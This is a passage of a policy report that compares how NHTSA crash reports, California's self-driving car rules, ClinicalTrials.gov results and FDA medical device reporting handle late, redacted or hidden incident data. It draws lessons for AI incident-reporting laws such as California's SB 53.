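| A death, a trip to hospital for treatment, an air bag deployment, or any strike of a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A tow truck removes a vehicle | No report | Within 5 days |
| More than $1,000 of property damage | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Property damage of $1,000 or less | No report | By the 15th of the next month, if the automated vehicle crashed alone or struck a vehicle or object |

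The five-day reporting period starts when the company has "notice" of the crash. NHTSA defines notice as information from any source, including a news report or a lawsuit, whether or not the company has verified it. A car maker therefore has to report even a doubtful allegation, and can correct the details later. SB 53, by contrast, does not define "discovering" an incident.

A late, incomplete or untruthful report can bring a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single report filed a year late could therefore cost about $10 million, ten times the maximum penalty for one violation of California's SB 53.

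### What NHTSA relaxed in 2025

Earlier versions of the order gave companies one day to report some crashes. The 2025 amendment gives them five days for all serious crashes. It also introduced the $1,000 threshold, and a tow-away alone no longer makes a driver-assistance crash reportable. NHTSA said it had kept the safety benefits while "reducing unnecessary burdens". The law firm Sidley writes in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* that the amendment "significantly eases" some duties but leaves the order's basic structure alone. Some people had expected the new administration to repeal the order.

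The four extra days probably matter little, since defect investigations take months or years. Dropping the tow-away trigger is a bigger loss, because it removes reports of some crashes that might have killed someone at a slightly higher speed. For example, NHTSA no longer gets a report if a car using driver assistance hits a barrier hard enough to need towing, but the air bags don't deploy and nobody goes to hospital.

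Some in the industry want the duty to be narrower still. Marsh (2026), who runs a company called Robo Shepherd, objects in *Proposed Amendments to Standing General Order 2021-01* that the definition of a crash includes many events that manufacturers cannot influence. His complaint has some merit, because a driver backing into a stationary robotaxi reveals nothing about the robotaxi's software. But the amendment already excludes the most trivial of these cases. If it excluded every crash that the software could not have influenced, the reporting company would have to decide which crashes those were, and investigators often want to find that out.

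Even with the higher threshold, Tesla's reports have kept growing. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted 236 driver-assistance crashes for July 2026, the most in any month, and four of them were fatal. The order does not require companies to report the number of miles driven with a system engaged, so nobody can use the reports alone to calculate a crash rate or tell whether the software became more dangerous.

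### What a redacted report leaves out

NHTSA publishes most of each report, but companies may claim that three fields contain confidential business information:

- the version of the automation;
- whether the vehicle was within the conditions the system was designed for;
- the narrative, which describes what happened.

A company must bracket the words in the narrative that it considers confidential and send NHTSA a separate request with its reasons. NHTSA asks companies to keep these claims narrow and warns that it may reject them. However, its reporting software redacts the bracketed words from the public version as soon as the company marks them, before any official has reviewed the claim.

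*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) found that Tesla had redacted the narrative in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redacted essentially none of theirs. Tesla has filed nearly 4,000 reports, about 85% of the industry's total for driver assistance, so the public cannot read the narrative in most driver-assistance reports.

In October 2025 a Tesla Model 3 stopped in the middle of a motorway in Seminole County, Florida. A lorry clipped it and pushed it into a second lorry, and the Tesla's driver died. TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes* describes Tesla's report on the crash.

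| Field | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Engagement status | "Verified Engaged" |
| Movement before the crash | "Stopped" |
| Speed before the crash | 0 mph |
| Software version | Redacted |
| Whether the car was within the system's approved operating area | Redacted |
| Narrative | Redacted |

An outsider can tell that driver assistance was engaged at some point in the 30 seconds before the crash and that the car had stopped, but not why it stopped. The software might have braked for an obstacle that did not exist, a known fault called phantom braking. That would suggest a defect. Or the driver might have fallen ill or asleep, and the system might have stopped the car because nobody was responding. In that case, the software would have worked more or less as intended, though stopping in a motorway lane is still dangerous. The visible fields also don't show whether the car was using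 Autopilot or Full Self-Driving.

The police and local newspapers had reported this crash without mentioning driver assistance. Lambert matched it to Tesla's report by converting the reported time to local time and comparing the place, vehicle and outcome with news coverage. He made a similar comparison in *Tesla confirms Full Self-Driving was active in a crash*, on the death of a teacher in Batavia. This method works for deaths, which usually make the news, but would miss most crashes that only injure people.

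When *The Washington Post* sued NHTSA for the hidden fields, Tesla told the court in 2025 that they should stay confidential because competitors could use them to judge how well each version of its software performed. That is plausible for the version field. It is a much weaker reason to remove a whole narrative, which could describe a car stopping in a traffic lane without revealing how the software works. NHTSA points out that police records and public databases already contain much of the same kind of crash information.

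NHTSA receives the full text of the reports, but researchers and journalists cannot easily look for patterns in the redacted versions. Safety therefore depends more heavily on the agency noticing those patterns.

### The inquiry into Tesla's late reports

Late crash reports delay NHTSA in noticing patterns. In August 2025 it opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding many reports the company had submitted several months or more after the crashes. Tesla had been required to report most of these crashes within one or five days of receiving notice of them. According to NHTSA (2025), Tesla sent many of the reports in a single batch and others on a rolling basis. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed. Medical device makers have also filed late reports.

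NHTSA sent Tesla its first detailed questions on 25 September. *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025) listed 123 possibly late reports and asked when Tesla had received notice of each crash. Those dates are decisive because the order sets no deadline that runs from the crash. If Tesla's systems took six months to alert the company to a crash, Tesla could argue that it had no notice until then. If all 123 reports broke the rules and counted as one related series, fines at the current rate would reach the $139 million maximum once each report was about 41 days late.

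NHTSA replaced this letter two weeks later. In September it had asked Tesla to list every reportable crash that the company knew about from customers but had not reported. In October it instead asked how Tesla handles customers' crash claims, particularly when the car's own data do not support them. A process is easier to describe than violations are to list, but the description is less useful to an investigator. But NHTSA also asked why Tesla had not reported a crash that killed four people, which the agency had read about in *The Independent*, and whether Tesla had finished searching its older data for others. It moved the deadline from 6 to 21 November.

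More than a year after the inquiry opened, NHTSA is not known to have announced a conclusion or a penalty, and TechRadar describes the investigation as continuing. The most informative result so far comes from a separate investigation. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that Tesla described limits in its data and labelling that prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. NHTSA believes this could have led Tesla to report too few crashes during part of the period. Missing reports may therefore be a bigger problem than late ones, and a fine for lateness would not recover the missing reports.

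### How investigators have used the reports

The visibility investigation also shows why the reports are worth collecting. Full Self-Driving relies on cameras and is supposed to warn the driver when glare, dust or similar conditions impair the cameras' view. NHTSA examined nine crashes, one of them fatal. It found seven of them through crash reports under the order or through the press, and all seven have report numbers. In the crashes it reviewed, the software failed to recognise the poor visibility or gave no warning until immediately before impact. In March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the investigation, which covers about 3.2 million vehicles, and added six more recent crashes from Tesla's reports.

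The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023, but Tesla did not report it under the order until 27 June 2024, 212 days later. The next day, Tesla began developing an update to the warning system. Filing the report may have prompted the work, or the same internal review may have led to both. Tesla later estimated that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed at the time. One of the seven numbered reports also appears on NHTSA's list of possibly late reports, so the delays affected evidence that investigators needed.

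Crash reports were a smaller part of another investigation, into Teslas that ran red lights or crossed into oncoming traffic. According to Electrek (2026), NHTSA had connected 80 violations to Full Self-Driving by December 2025, having learned of 62 from drivers' complaints, 14 from Tesla and four from the media. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything has no crash to report, so the gap does not show that Tesla concealed the rest. Regulators need complaints as well as company reports to find such near misses. NHTSA twice gave Tesla more time to answer its questions in the investigation.

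The data also contain labeling errors. NHTSA warns that under earlier versions of the order, some companies described driver assistance as automated driving, and others did the reverse. A researcher who compared the two groups without correcting these errors would have counted some crashes in the wrong group.

### What Cruise left out

A prompt report can also mislead. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver struck a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a robotaxi belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi ran her over and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

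Cruise met state and federal officials the next day. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars, later said that the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped. Cruise said it had played the whole video. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, concluded that staff had meant to rely on the video to show the dragging, but that a poor internet connection had probably kept some officials from seeing it properly. Staff did not mention the dragging to the officials, although more than 100 Cruise employees already knew about it.

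The written reports were worse, because connection problems could not explain what they left out. Cruise sent NHTSA the report that the order then required within a day, and an update after ten days. Both described the collision but omitted the dragging. The omission mattered because the collision and the dragging had different causes. A human driver had started the collision, and even a very good robotaxi might have hit the woman. The dragging resulted from a decision by Cruise's software, which had misidentified the type of crash. Cruise later recalled 950 vehicles to correct this error.

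The DMV learned about the dragging from another government agency, asked Cruise for the full video and received it on 13 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits to operate without a driver, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its technology.

The penalties took longer.

| Authority | Date | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | June 2024 | $112,500 |
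| NHTSA | September 2024 | $1.5 million |
| US Justice Department | November 2024 | $500,000 |

Cruise admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and prosecutors agreed to defer prosecution. The three penalties total about $2.1 million, very little compared with the billions General Motors had spent on the company. Losing the permits did far more damage. Cruise's chief executive resigned within weeks of the suspension, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

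Officials discovered the omission because the car had recorded a video and two agencies had compared what they knew. The video and the comparison would have helped little if only Cruise had held a copy of the video and nobody had asked for it. If Cruise had filed the kind of brief report that SB 53 requires, a sentence about the first collision would have looked complete to an official who had no other evidence. Frontier developers also don't need a permit that California could suspend.

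### Why disengagement reports could not be compared

California tried to measure problems before they caused crashes. It required companies testing self-driving cars on its roads to report their disengagements each year, meaning how many times the automation failed or a safety driver took over. The DMV published the counts along with the miles driven, and journalists used them to rank the companies.

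The rule covered failures of the technology and takeovers required for safe driving, but companies could disagree about which takeovers were required. Apple first counted nearly every takeover, and its 2018 figures came to about one every 1.1 miles. It told the DMV that it had changed its method during the year to count only "important" disengagements, those that might otherwise have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. By that method it had 28 in 56,135 miles, or about one every 2,000 miles. The software may have improved, but that could hardly account for a difference of more than a thousandfold. Waymo reported about one every 11,000 miles that year.

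Driving conditions distorted the figures just as much. Suppose a car needs help once every 1,000 miles on motorways and once every 50 miles in a city centre (both numbers are invented). A company that drives 90% of its miles on motorways will report one disengagement every 345 miles, but the same car will average one every 55 miles if 90% of its driving is in the city. Kyle Vogt, who then ran Cruise's technology, made a similar complaint in 2020, since Cruise tested mainly in San Francisco. Ranking companies by these figures also gave them a reason to choose easy roads, and gave safety drivers a reason to hesitate before taking over, which could be dangerous.

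The DMV has now replaced these reports under rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). It explains in its *Final Statement of Reasons* that the old rule made companies report too many routine deactivations that had nothing to do with safety. Companies must now report a takeover only if the test driver was responding to a system failure, meaning a malfunction or deterioration that kept the automation from driving reliably.

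This removes a lot of useless data, but companies now have to interpret what counts as a malfunction. Suppose a test driver grabs the wheel because the car is about to turn in front of a tram. If engineers later find that every component worked as designed and the software made a bad choice, the company could argue that there was no malfunction to report. Yet such choices are arguably what the public most needs to know about.

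Other parts of the new rules make up for some of this. Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) explains that, depending on their permits, companies must also report collisions and vehicles that get stuck. Since July 2026, police officers who see a self-driving car break a traffic law have been able to send the company a notice, which it must answer within 72 hours. The DMV can also demand information about risky behaviour. The DMV can therefore learn about some failures from people outside the company who have no stake in how the company classifies them.

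The DMV also still controls the permits. In November 2026 it barred Waymo's vehicles from the state's freeways after several incidents, calling them an "imminent hazard" (Kelety, 2026, *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*).

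## Results of clinical trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the United States must show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) results from clinical trials, which it usually runs or pays for itself. An AI developer that evaluates its own model is in a similar position, because it designs the test, holds the data and makes money if the product passes. Since 2007, federal law has required sponsors, the companies and institutions responsible for trials, to register many of their trials and post the results, including unfavorable ones. Many sponsors have posted results late or not at all, and the FDA is not known to have fined any of them.

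### Why Congress wanted the results

In *Memorandum and Order*, a federal court ruling in a lawsuit over missing results, Judge Buchwald (2020) explains how the law came about. The government opened a public register of trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000. It covered only serious or life-threatening diseases, and sponsors could choose which results to release. In 2004 Congress raised concerns about several approved products whose unfavourable results the public had not seen. It later questioned whether sponsors were misleading people by posting only favourable results.

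Under the Food and Drug Administration Amendments Act of 2007, a sponsor must register a trial within 21 days of enrolling the first patient. It must normally post basic results within a year of completing the trial. These include the number of patients who dropped out, the outcomes with their statistical tests, and whether any agreement restricts the investigator from discussing the results. (The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 had a similar rule about outside testers, which lawmakers dropped.)

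Registration matters because a sponsor that measures many outcomes can often find a favorable one to report, even if the drug doesn't work. Suppose a sponsor tests a useless drug on 20 independent outcomes, each with a 2.5% chance of showing a statistically significant benefit by luck. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.975^20, or about 40%. If the sponsor has to name one primary outcome in advance, the chance of a false success on that outcome is 2.5%.

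A frontier developer can run 20 evaluations and summarize the most reassuring ones, much as a trial sponsor that hasn't registered its outcomes in advance can choose which to report after seeing the results. The developer's published framework limits this somewhat, but SB 53 does not require it to name each test and its failing score before running the test.

### Which trials count and when results fall due

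The duty to post results applies only to "applicable clinical trials". *The importance of ClinicalTrials.gov in informing trial design, conduct, and results* reports that the register held more than 500,000 studies by July 2024 and that the law did not cover most of them. It excludes studies such as observational studies, studies of behavioural treatments, phase 1 drug trials (the earliest and usually smallest) and feasibility studies of medical devices.

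Most of these exclusions are defensible, since an observational study, for example, doesn't test a company's product the way a clinical trial does. But they make compliance hard to judge from outside. In a letter refusing to commit to more enforcement, the FDA (2024) wrote that no software could reliably identify the trials the law covers, so its staff had to check non-public documents by hand. An outsider who finds no results can't be sure whether the law was broken or didn't apply, as was the case for the researchers who looked for bias audits in New York City.

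The definition excluded most of the British university trials that were missing results on the US register. *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that 1,468 of the universities' trials still had no results there in October 2020, more than 395 days after completion, but only four of them appeared to break US law. The true number of violations was probably higher, because the data did not yet reflect Buchwald's ruling of that February.

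Sponsors can also postpone the deadline. If a trial ends before the FDA first approves the product, the sponsor can certify this, and the Act then makes the results due 30 days after approval. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which runs the register, may extend a deadline for good cause. Waiting for approval does little harm to doctors, who get the results at about the time they can first prescribe the drug, but researchers planning a trial of a similar product may repeat a failure that another company already knows about. The FDA's latest count of missing results covers only trials past their deadlines, so it does not show how many others have been postponed.

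### The late rule and the exempted trials

Congress gave the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) until September 2010 to issue detailed regulations. HHS issued them in September 2016, and they took effect on 18 January 2017, more than nine years after the Act passed.

The Act already required results to be posted for approved products. It let HHS decide whether to require them for products the FDA had not approved, and HHS required them only for trials completed on or after the day its rule took effect. If a company abandoned a drug after a failed trial in 2014, it still has no duty under the Act to post the results.

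HHS went further in the preamble to its rule, saying it would judge whether a product was approved as of the day the trial ended. A 2012 trial of a drug approved in 2014 therefore counted as a trial of an unapproved drug, and the sponsor could keep the results off the register. Because companies generally have to complete trials before they can get approval, this exempted many of the trials behind drugs that patients were already taking.

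Charles Seife, an investigative journalist, and Peter Lurie, a former FDA official, sued. One of Seife's examples was a trial of the antibiotic omadacycline. Its maker, Paratek, had said that 790 patients were enrolled, but the register later showed that the company had stopped the trial in 2012 with 143. The FDA approved the drug in 2018, and the results were still missing when Buchwald ruled. Another example was a trial of eteplirsen, a drug that cost at least $300,000 a year and was used for a rare muscle disease. The trial's results appeared on the register a month after Seife told the court they were missing.

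Judge Buchwald rejected HHS's reading in February 2020. The Act requires results for a drug that "is approved", and she held that the present tense meant approved now. HHS argued that sponsors would suddenly have to post results for nearly a decade of old trials. She replied that HHS had created this problem itself by telling sponsors, contrary to the Act, that they did not have to post those results.

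Seife could bring the case because the Act entitles the public to the results, and US courts treat being denied such information as an injury. A journalist would have a much weaker claim to an incident report that a developer sends to California, New York or Illinois, since those states exempt the reports from public-records requests. If an agency interpreted one of those reporting duties too narrowly, outsiders might have no way to challenge the interpretation and might not even learn of it.

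### How many sponsors report

Researchers and the FDA have measured compliance in different ways. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), whose figures appear in *Obstacles to the reuse of study metadata in ClinicalTrials.gov*, counted the results sponsors posted on time. The FDA (2026) counted overdue trials with no results. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* covers seven universities and is not limited to trials under the Act.

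| Trials counted | Period | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 4,209 covered trials due to report | Data from September 2019 | 1,722 (41%) had results by the one-year deadline |
| Overdue trials "highly likely" to be covered | Not disclosed; announced April 2026 | 29.6% had no results |
| 1,091 trials affiliated with seven California universities | Completed 2014–2017 | 500 (46%) had results on the register |

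The reporting rates of 41% in 2019 and about 70% in 2026 can't be compared directly, because only the 2026 figure counts late results. King & Spalding's *FDA Reminds Sponsors and Researchers to Disclose Clinical Trial Results to ClinicalTrials.gov* (2026) notes that the FDA did not say which years it had analysed or how the missing results were split between drugs and devices.

A trial with no results on the register may still have results in a journal. Within five years of completion, 81% of the California trials had results reported somewhere. *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results*, from the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society, also reports that most sponsors had published the results of completed studies that the FDA requires or companies promise after a drug's approval.

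Journal articles are not a full substitute for register entries. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, compared the two for phase III (large, late-stage) trials published in leading journals between January 2016 and June 2017. In 74% of the trials, at least one result in the article differed from the register. Some of these differences may be trivial, but a reader with only one version could not have spotted them.

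### Why results are late or missing

DeVito and colleagues found that trials funded by the US government complied less often than trials funded by industry, as did an earlier study by Anderson and colleagues (2015). If concealment for profit were the main cause of non-compliance, industry-funded trials should comply less often. Commercial motives are surely still part of the explanation. In April 2026 Marty Makary, then the FDA's commissioner, accused companies of suppressing unfavourable results, and mentioned their share prices.

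Poor administration fits this pattern better, since a university may have no office that keeps track of deadlines. National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026), a guide for sponsors, lists the usual failures:

- nobody tracks the completion dates of several trials at once;
- staff take too long to clean and finalize the data;
- sponsors, contractors and hospitals do not coordinate their work.

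*Evaluation of Oncology Trial Results Reporting Over a 10-Year Period* reports that researchers have also blamed missing results on a lack of time and money to write up trials, and on journal editors' reluctance to publish some of them. That reluctance can explain a missing article but not a missing entry on a government register, because journal editors don't decide what appears there. The register does have a quality check, and some of the sponsors the FDA wrote to in 2026 may have submitted results that had not yet passed it.

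### Hundreds of warnings and no fines

The FDA usually begins with a preliminary notice, which invites the sponsor to correct the problem. If the sponsor doesn't, the agency can issue a formal notice of noncompliance. A sponsor that still hasn't complied 30 days later faces a fine of up to $10,000 a day. The FDA can't impose this daily fine without first sending the formal notice, however late the results are.

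The FDA sent its first formal notice in April 2021, to Acceleron Pharma, more than 13 years after the Act passed. RAPS's *FDA could do more to enforce ClinicalTrials.gov* reports that researchers who requested the agency's records found only 58 preliminary notices from 2013 to April 2021, although they had identified thousands of noncompliant trials. *Results May Vary, But Reporting Shouldn't* (Wicks and Clissold, 2026) reports totals of 232 preliminary and eight formal notices by 24 April 2026.

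In July, the penalty column in the FDA's public table of notices, *ClinicalTrials.gov*, was still empty. *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (Russo, 2026) reports that two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, received letters in October. Even if both letters are formal notices, the FDA has issued only about ten, while its March 2026 reminders concerned more than 3,000 trials.

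The campaign group Universities Allied for Essential Medicines asked the FDA in 2023 to send at least 250 preliminary notices a year. The agency sent 39 that year, according to Arnall Golden Gregory's *Open Up Your Eyes* (2024). The FDA refused the request, saying it had to balance this work against other compliance programmes with a more direct effect on public health. It also pointed out that a fine requires evidence, witnesses and possibly a hearing and two rounds of appeal.

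Another reason the FDA gave for concentrating on unapproved products is that its published reviews and product labels already contain fuller information about approved ones. That is a fair point about safety and effectiveness, but those sources are less useful to a researcher like Seife, who wants to check whether the FDA's own review was sound.

The agency also said that preliminary notices work very well. Only about 3% have led to a formal notice, which partly supports this claim, but the FDA closed some of the other cases without posted results after the company had gone out of business. UAEM agrees that the notices usually bring compliance, but sees this as a reason to send many more. The available evidence favors UAEM's argument, at least for preliminary notices, which cost the agency much less than imposing a fine.

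The FDA also wrote that its inspectors had found few violations in more than 430 inspections. But it later found that results were missing for nearly 30% of trials past their reporting deadline. The sponsors it inspects may be more careful than others, or may tidy up their records when they know an inspector is coming.

Courts cannot easily make the FDA do more. Seife and Lurie also asked Buchwald to order NIH to label noncompliant trials on the register, but she refused. The FDA must send a notice only if it "determines" that a sponsor has failed to comply, and she held that courts cannot review its failure to make that determination. NIH's labels have to state any penalty and whether the sponsor has corrected the record, so NIH has nothing to post until the FDA has acted. *Court determines that decades worth of missing data must be published* (FDA Law Blog, 2020) pointed out that sponsors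 now owed the old results, but enforcement still depended on the FDA's discretion.

### Whether registration changed the results

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) covers 55 large heart trials of drugs and dietary supplements funded by the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, two (8%) did. Investigators registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

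Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. About the same proportion of the later trials used a placebo, so they did not face tougher comparisons. Many of them had industry support, which would if anything have favoured positive results. Unpublished trials cannot explain much either, because nearly all trials of this size are published.

Their best evidence is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a cardiovascular measure that the investigators had not declared as a primary outcome. If those investigators had been free to choose their main outcome after seeing the results, almost half the trials could have reported a success, not far below the 57% rate among the earlier trials.

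Still, this is a before-and-after comparison. Every later trial was registered and no earlier one was, so the effect of registration cannot be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Approvals of new heart drugs had been falling since about 1998, so there may have been fewer effective treatments to test. Patients in the later trials may also have had better ordinary care, which would make any added benefit from a new drug smaller.

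Another problem is that 18 of the 25 later trials received their first funding before the register opened to the public, so many investigators must have registered partway through. Registering late still limits what investigators can claim if they haven't yet seen the results, but less than registering at the start does. The decline also began seven years before Congress passed the 2007 Act, so the study is evidence about declaring outcomes in advance and provides little evidence about compulsory posting of results.

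*Registration, results reporting, and publication bias of clinical trials supporting FDA approval* tests the Act more directly, using trials behind neuropsychiatric drugs.

| | Trials before the Act applied | Trials covered by the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Posted results on the register | 10 of 101 | 41 of 41 |
| Positive trials left unpublished or published misleadingly | 0 of 72 | 0 of 35 |
| Other trials left unpublished | 10 of 29 | 0 of 6 |
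| Other trials published misleadingly | 7 of 29 | 1 of 6 |

The rise in posted results, from 10% to 100%, is far too large to be chance. The fall in hidden or misleading reports is less certain, because only six of the covered trials were not positive. The sample also includes only trials that supported successful FDA applications, whose sponsors had the most to lose by displeasing the agency. Compliance could be much worse for trials of abandoned products.

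The share of positive trials in this sample rose from 71% to 85%, whereas it fell in the heart trials. The sample includes only approved uses, so the rise is little evidence about drugs in general. But it shows that researchers can't judge a disclosure law's success by a drop in favourable results alone.

### Public tracking of late sponsors

With few official notices available, researchers at the University of Oxford's Bennett Institute for Applied Data Science started publishing their own list of sponsors that were late in reporting trial results. *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?* names and ranks sponsors, shows how many days overdue each trial is and estimates the fines the government could have collected. The institute was still updating the list in November 2026.

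The tracker provides much of the information that an official compliance register would, at little cost to the government, although its compilers cannot see the confidential documents that FDA staff use to decide whether a trial is covered. A similar project for frontier AI could check whether developers had published frameworks and transparency reports, but it could not list missing incident reports, because nobody outside the company and the state knows which reports are due.

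No study appears to have measured whether the Oxford tracker made sponsors report sooner. Comparing compliance before and after its launch would not answer this question, because the first deadlines under the final rule came only in January 2018 and there is little earlier data.

The FDA had a good opportunity to test something similar in March 2026, when it sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers on a single day. If it had sent them to a random half first and to the rest six months later, it could have measured how many more trial results were reported because of the reminders.

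## Injuries and malfunctions of medical devices

The FDA also regulates medical devices, from pacemakers to blood glucose meters, and receives more than a million reports a year of deaths, injuries and malfunctions involving them. Doctors and researchers search the agency's public database for dangerous products. But for about two decades the FDA let selected companies report millions of incidents elsewhere, where almost nobody outside the agency could see them.

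### What device makers must report

The reporting rule dates from 1984, according to FDA's *Medical Device Reporting*. A manufacturer must now report when it receives information, from any source, that "reasonably suggests" its device may have caused or contributed to a death or serious injury (eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*). It must also report a harmless malfunction if a repeat would be likely to cause or contribute to such harm. If an infusion pump stops during treatment and a nurse notices before the patient is harmed, the manufacturer probably has to report the malfunction. SB 53 has no similar rule for near misses, except for some cases of deception.

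FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who reports to whom, and how quickly.

| Who reports | Event | Recipient | Deadline after becoming aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Manufacturer | Event that requires action to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, or that the FDA has designated | FDA | 5 working days |
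| Hospital or similar facility | Death | FDA and manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital or similar facility | Serious injury | Manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |

Hospitals do not have to report malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the FDA depends on manufacturers to pass on what they hear about these.

Under *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a manufacturer is considered aware of an event once any of its employees is aware of it. SB 53 does not specify whether an employee's awareness of an incident counts as the developer's.

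The public database is called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience. Manufacturers supply more than 95% of its reports, according to RAPS.

### The reports outside the public database

In *Hidden FDA Reports Detail Harm Caused By Scores Of Medical Devices*, a 2019 investigation by Kaiser Health News (now KFF Health News), former FDA official Larry Kessler described how the exemption began. After scandals over unreported problems led to criminal penalties for device companies, thousands of reports arrived each month, and about 15 staff had to review them. Many were so similar that Kessler called reading them one by one "mind-numbing".

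He proposed that companies with an exemption send a spreadsheet every quarter, half-year or year instead. Reviewers could then look for new problems and sudden increases in known ones. The FDA called this alternative summary reporting. Jeff Shuren, who ran the agency's device centre, dated it to 1997 (*Statement on agency’s efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*), although Kessler said it launched in 2000.

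According to Kessler, the FDA at first published its short list of exempted devices. It went on to grant 108 exemptions, and by 2019 it refused to give journalists a complete list. Robert Califf, the FDA's commissioner until 2017, told the journalists he had never heard of the programme.

The journalists found that companies had reported at least 1.1 million incidents this way since 2016. Companies still had to report nearly all deaths publicly, but the programme covered serious injuries as well as malfunctions. Anyone who wanted the details had to file a records request, which could take up to two years.

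In June 2019 the FDA formally ended the programme, revoked the last 13 manufacturers' exemptions and released the data. KFF Health News' *Five Things We Found In The FDA's Hidden Device Database* counted 5.7 million incidents, while MedTech Dive reported more than six million. The difference may arise because KFF's journalists counted each report number only once, and some companies had reused numbers. The data were awkward to use because the FDA released them only as compressed files, one for each year (Lenz, 2019, *FDA Updates MDR Program in an Effort to Increase Transparency*).

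Shuren defended the programme as a way to review well-known problems efficiently, so that staff could concentrate on new and poorly understood ones. Product labels often already described the exempted problems. The released data partly support him. Glucose meters accounted for 2.4 million incidents and dental implants for 2.1 million, together about four-fifths of the total. Reading each of those reports would have taken a small staff away from more urgent work.

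But this was a reason for the FDA to accept spreadsheets, which it could also have published. From 2017 it did require a public "companion" report giving the number of events in each quarterly summary. Secrecy also had commercial value. Christine Posin, a former device company manager, told KFF Health News that sales representatives could show doctors only the public reports and leave out the rest.

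The FDA also failed to keep ineligible events out of the summaries. The released data included 176 deaths. The rules allowed about two-thirds of them because they involved certain older heart valves. Of the 59 that did not qualify, only eight appeared to have been revised in later summaries. The FDA replied that ineligible deaths made up 0.001% of all reports. But deaths should be the easiest misfiled events to spot, and nobody knows how many injuries companies misfiled.

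### One device, two counts

A surgical stapler cuts and seals tissue or blood vessels, and a patient can bleed to death if it fails on a major vessel. Douglas Kwazneski, a surgeon, saw one lock up while he was helping to remove an appendix. He searched MAUDE and found nothing, but more than two-thirds of the leading surgeons he then surveyed had experienced a stapler malfunction or knew a colleague who had.

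Covidien, a stapler maker now owned by Medtronic, says the FDA invited it in 2001 to report malfunctions in quarterly summaries (KFF Health News). In 2016, the company reported 84 injuries or malfunctions in MAUDE, the FDA's public database, and nearly 10,000 through the hidden database, according to a later KFF Health News article. Less than 1% of the total was therefore public.

Comparisons between manufacturers would have been even more misleading. Ethicon, the other major maker, said it had not used the exemption, so all its reports should have been public. A hospital that compared the two companies in MAUDE could easily have concluded that Covidien's staplers were safer.

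Medtronic stopped using the exemption in July 2017, but the public count for staplers stayed low, at 79 in 2018. Its reports about staples, which the database lists separately, rose from 1,000 in 2015 to 11,000 in 2018. Many of the missing stapler incidents may have been reported under staples instead. If so, a surgeon searching for "stapler" would still have missed them after the company started reporting publicly.

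The FDA had the confidential reports throughout, and one of its officials, S. Lori Brown, used them in a 2004 journal article. The article also called the 112 publicly reported deaths from 1994 to 2001 a "reason for concern". Yet the agency began its review of stapler safety soon after the journalists published their findings in March 2019, and it later moved the devices into a higher-risk class. The timing suggests that publicity prompted the FDA to act after years of confidential reports had not. AI laws that send incident reports only to officials may have the same weakness.

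### Summary reports after 2019

The FDA had already introduced a replacement in 2018, the Voluntary Malfunction Summary Reporting Program. It lets companies report some malfunctions in quarterly summaries, but these appear in MAUDE and cannot include deaths or serious injuries. More than 5,600 types of device, or 87% of all types, are eligible.

This is a clear improvement, but each summary is still one entry in the database, so a person who counts entries would count a summary of 156 events as one event. Manufacturers can also still ask for other exemptions. Before 2019, the FDA let makers of pelvic mesh attach as many as 1,175 injuries alleged in lawsuits to a single report, and let makers of heart devices report hundreds of deaths at a time from patient registries.

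HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of the summary reports filed from July 2019 to June 2025. They found 6,308 reports covering 159,503 events, or about 25 per report. High-risk devices accounted for 91% of the events. The annual number of summary reports more than doubled, from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024.

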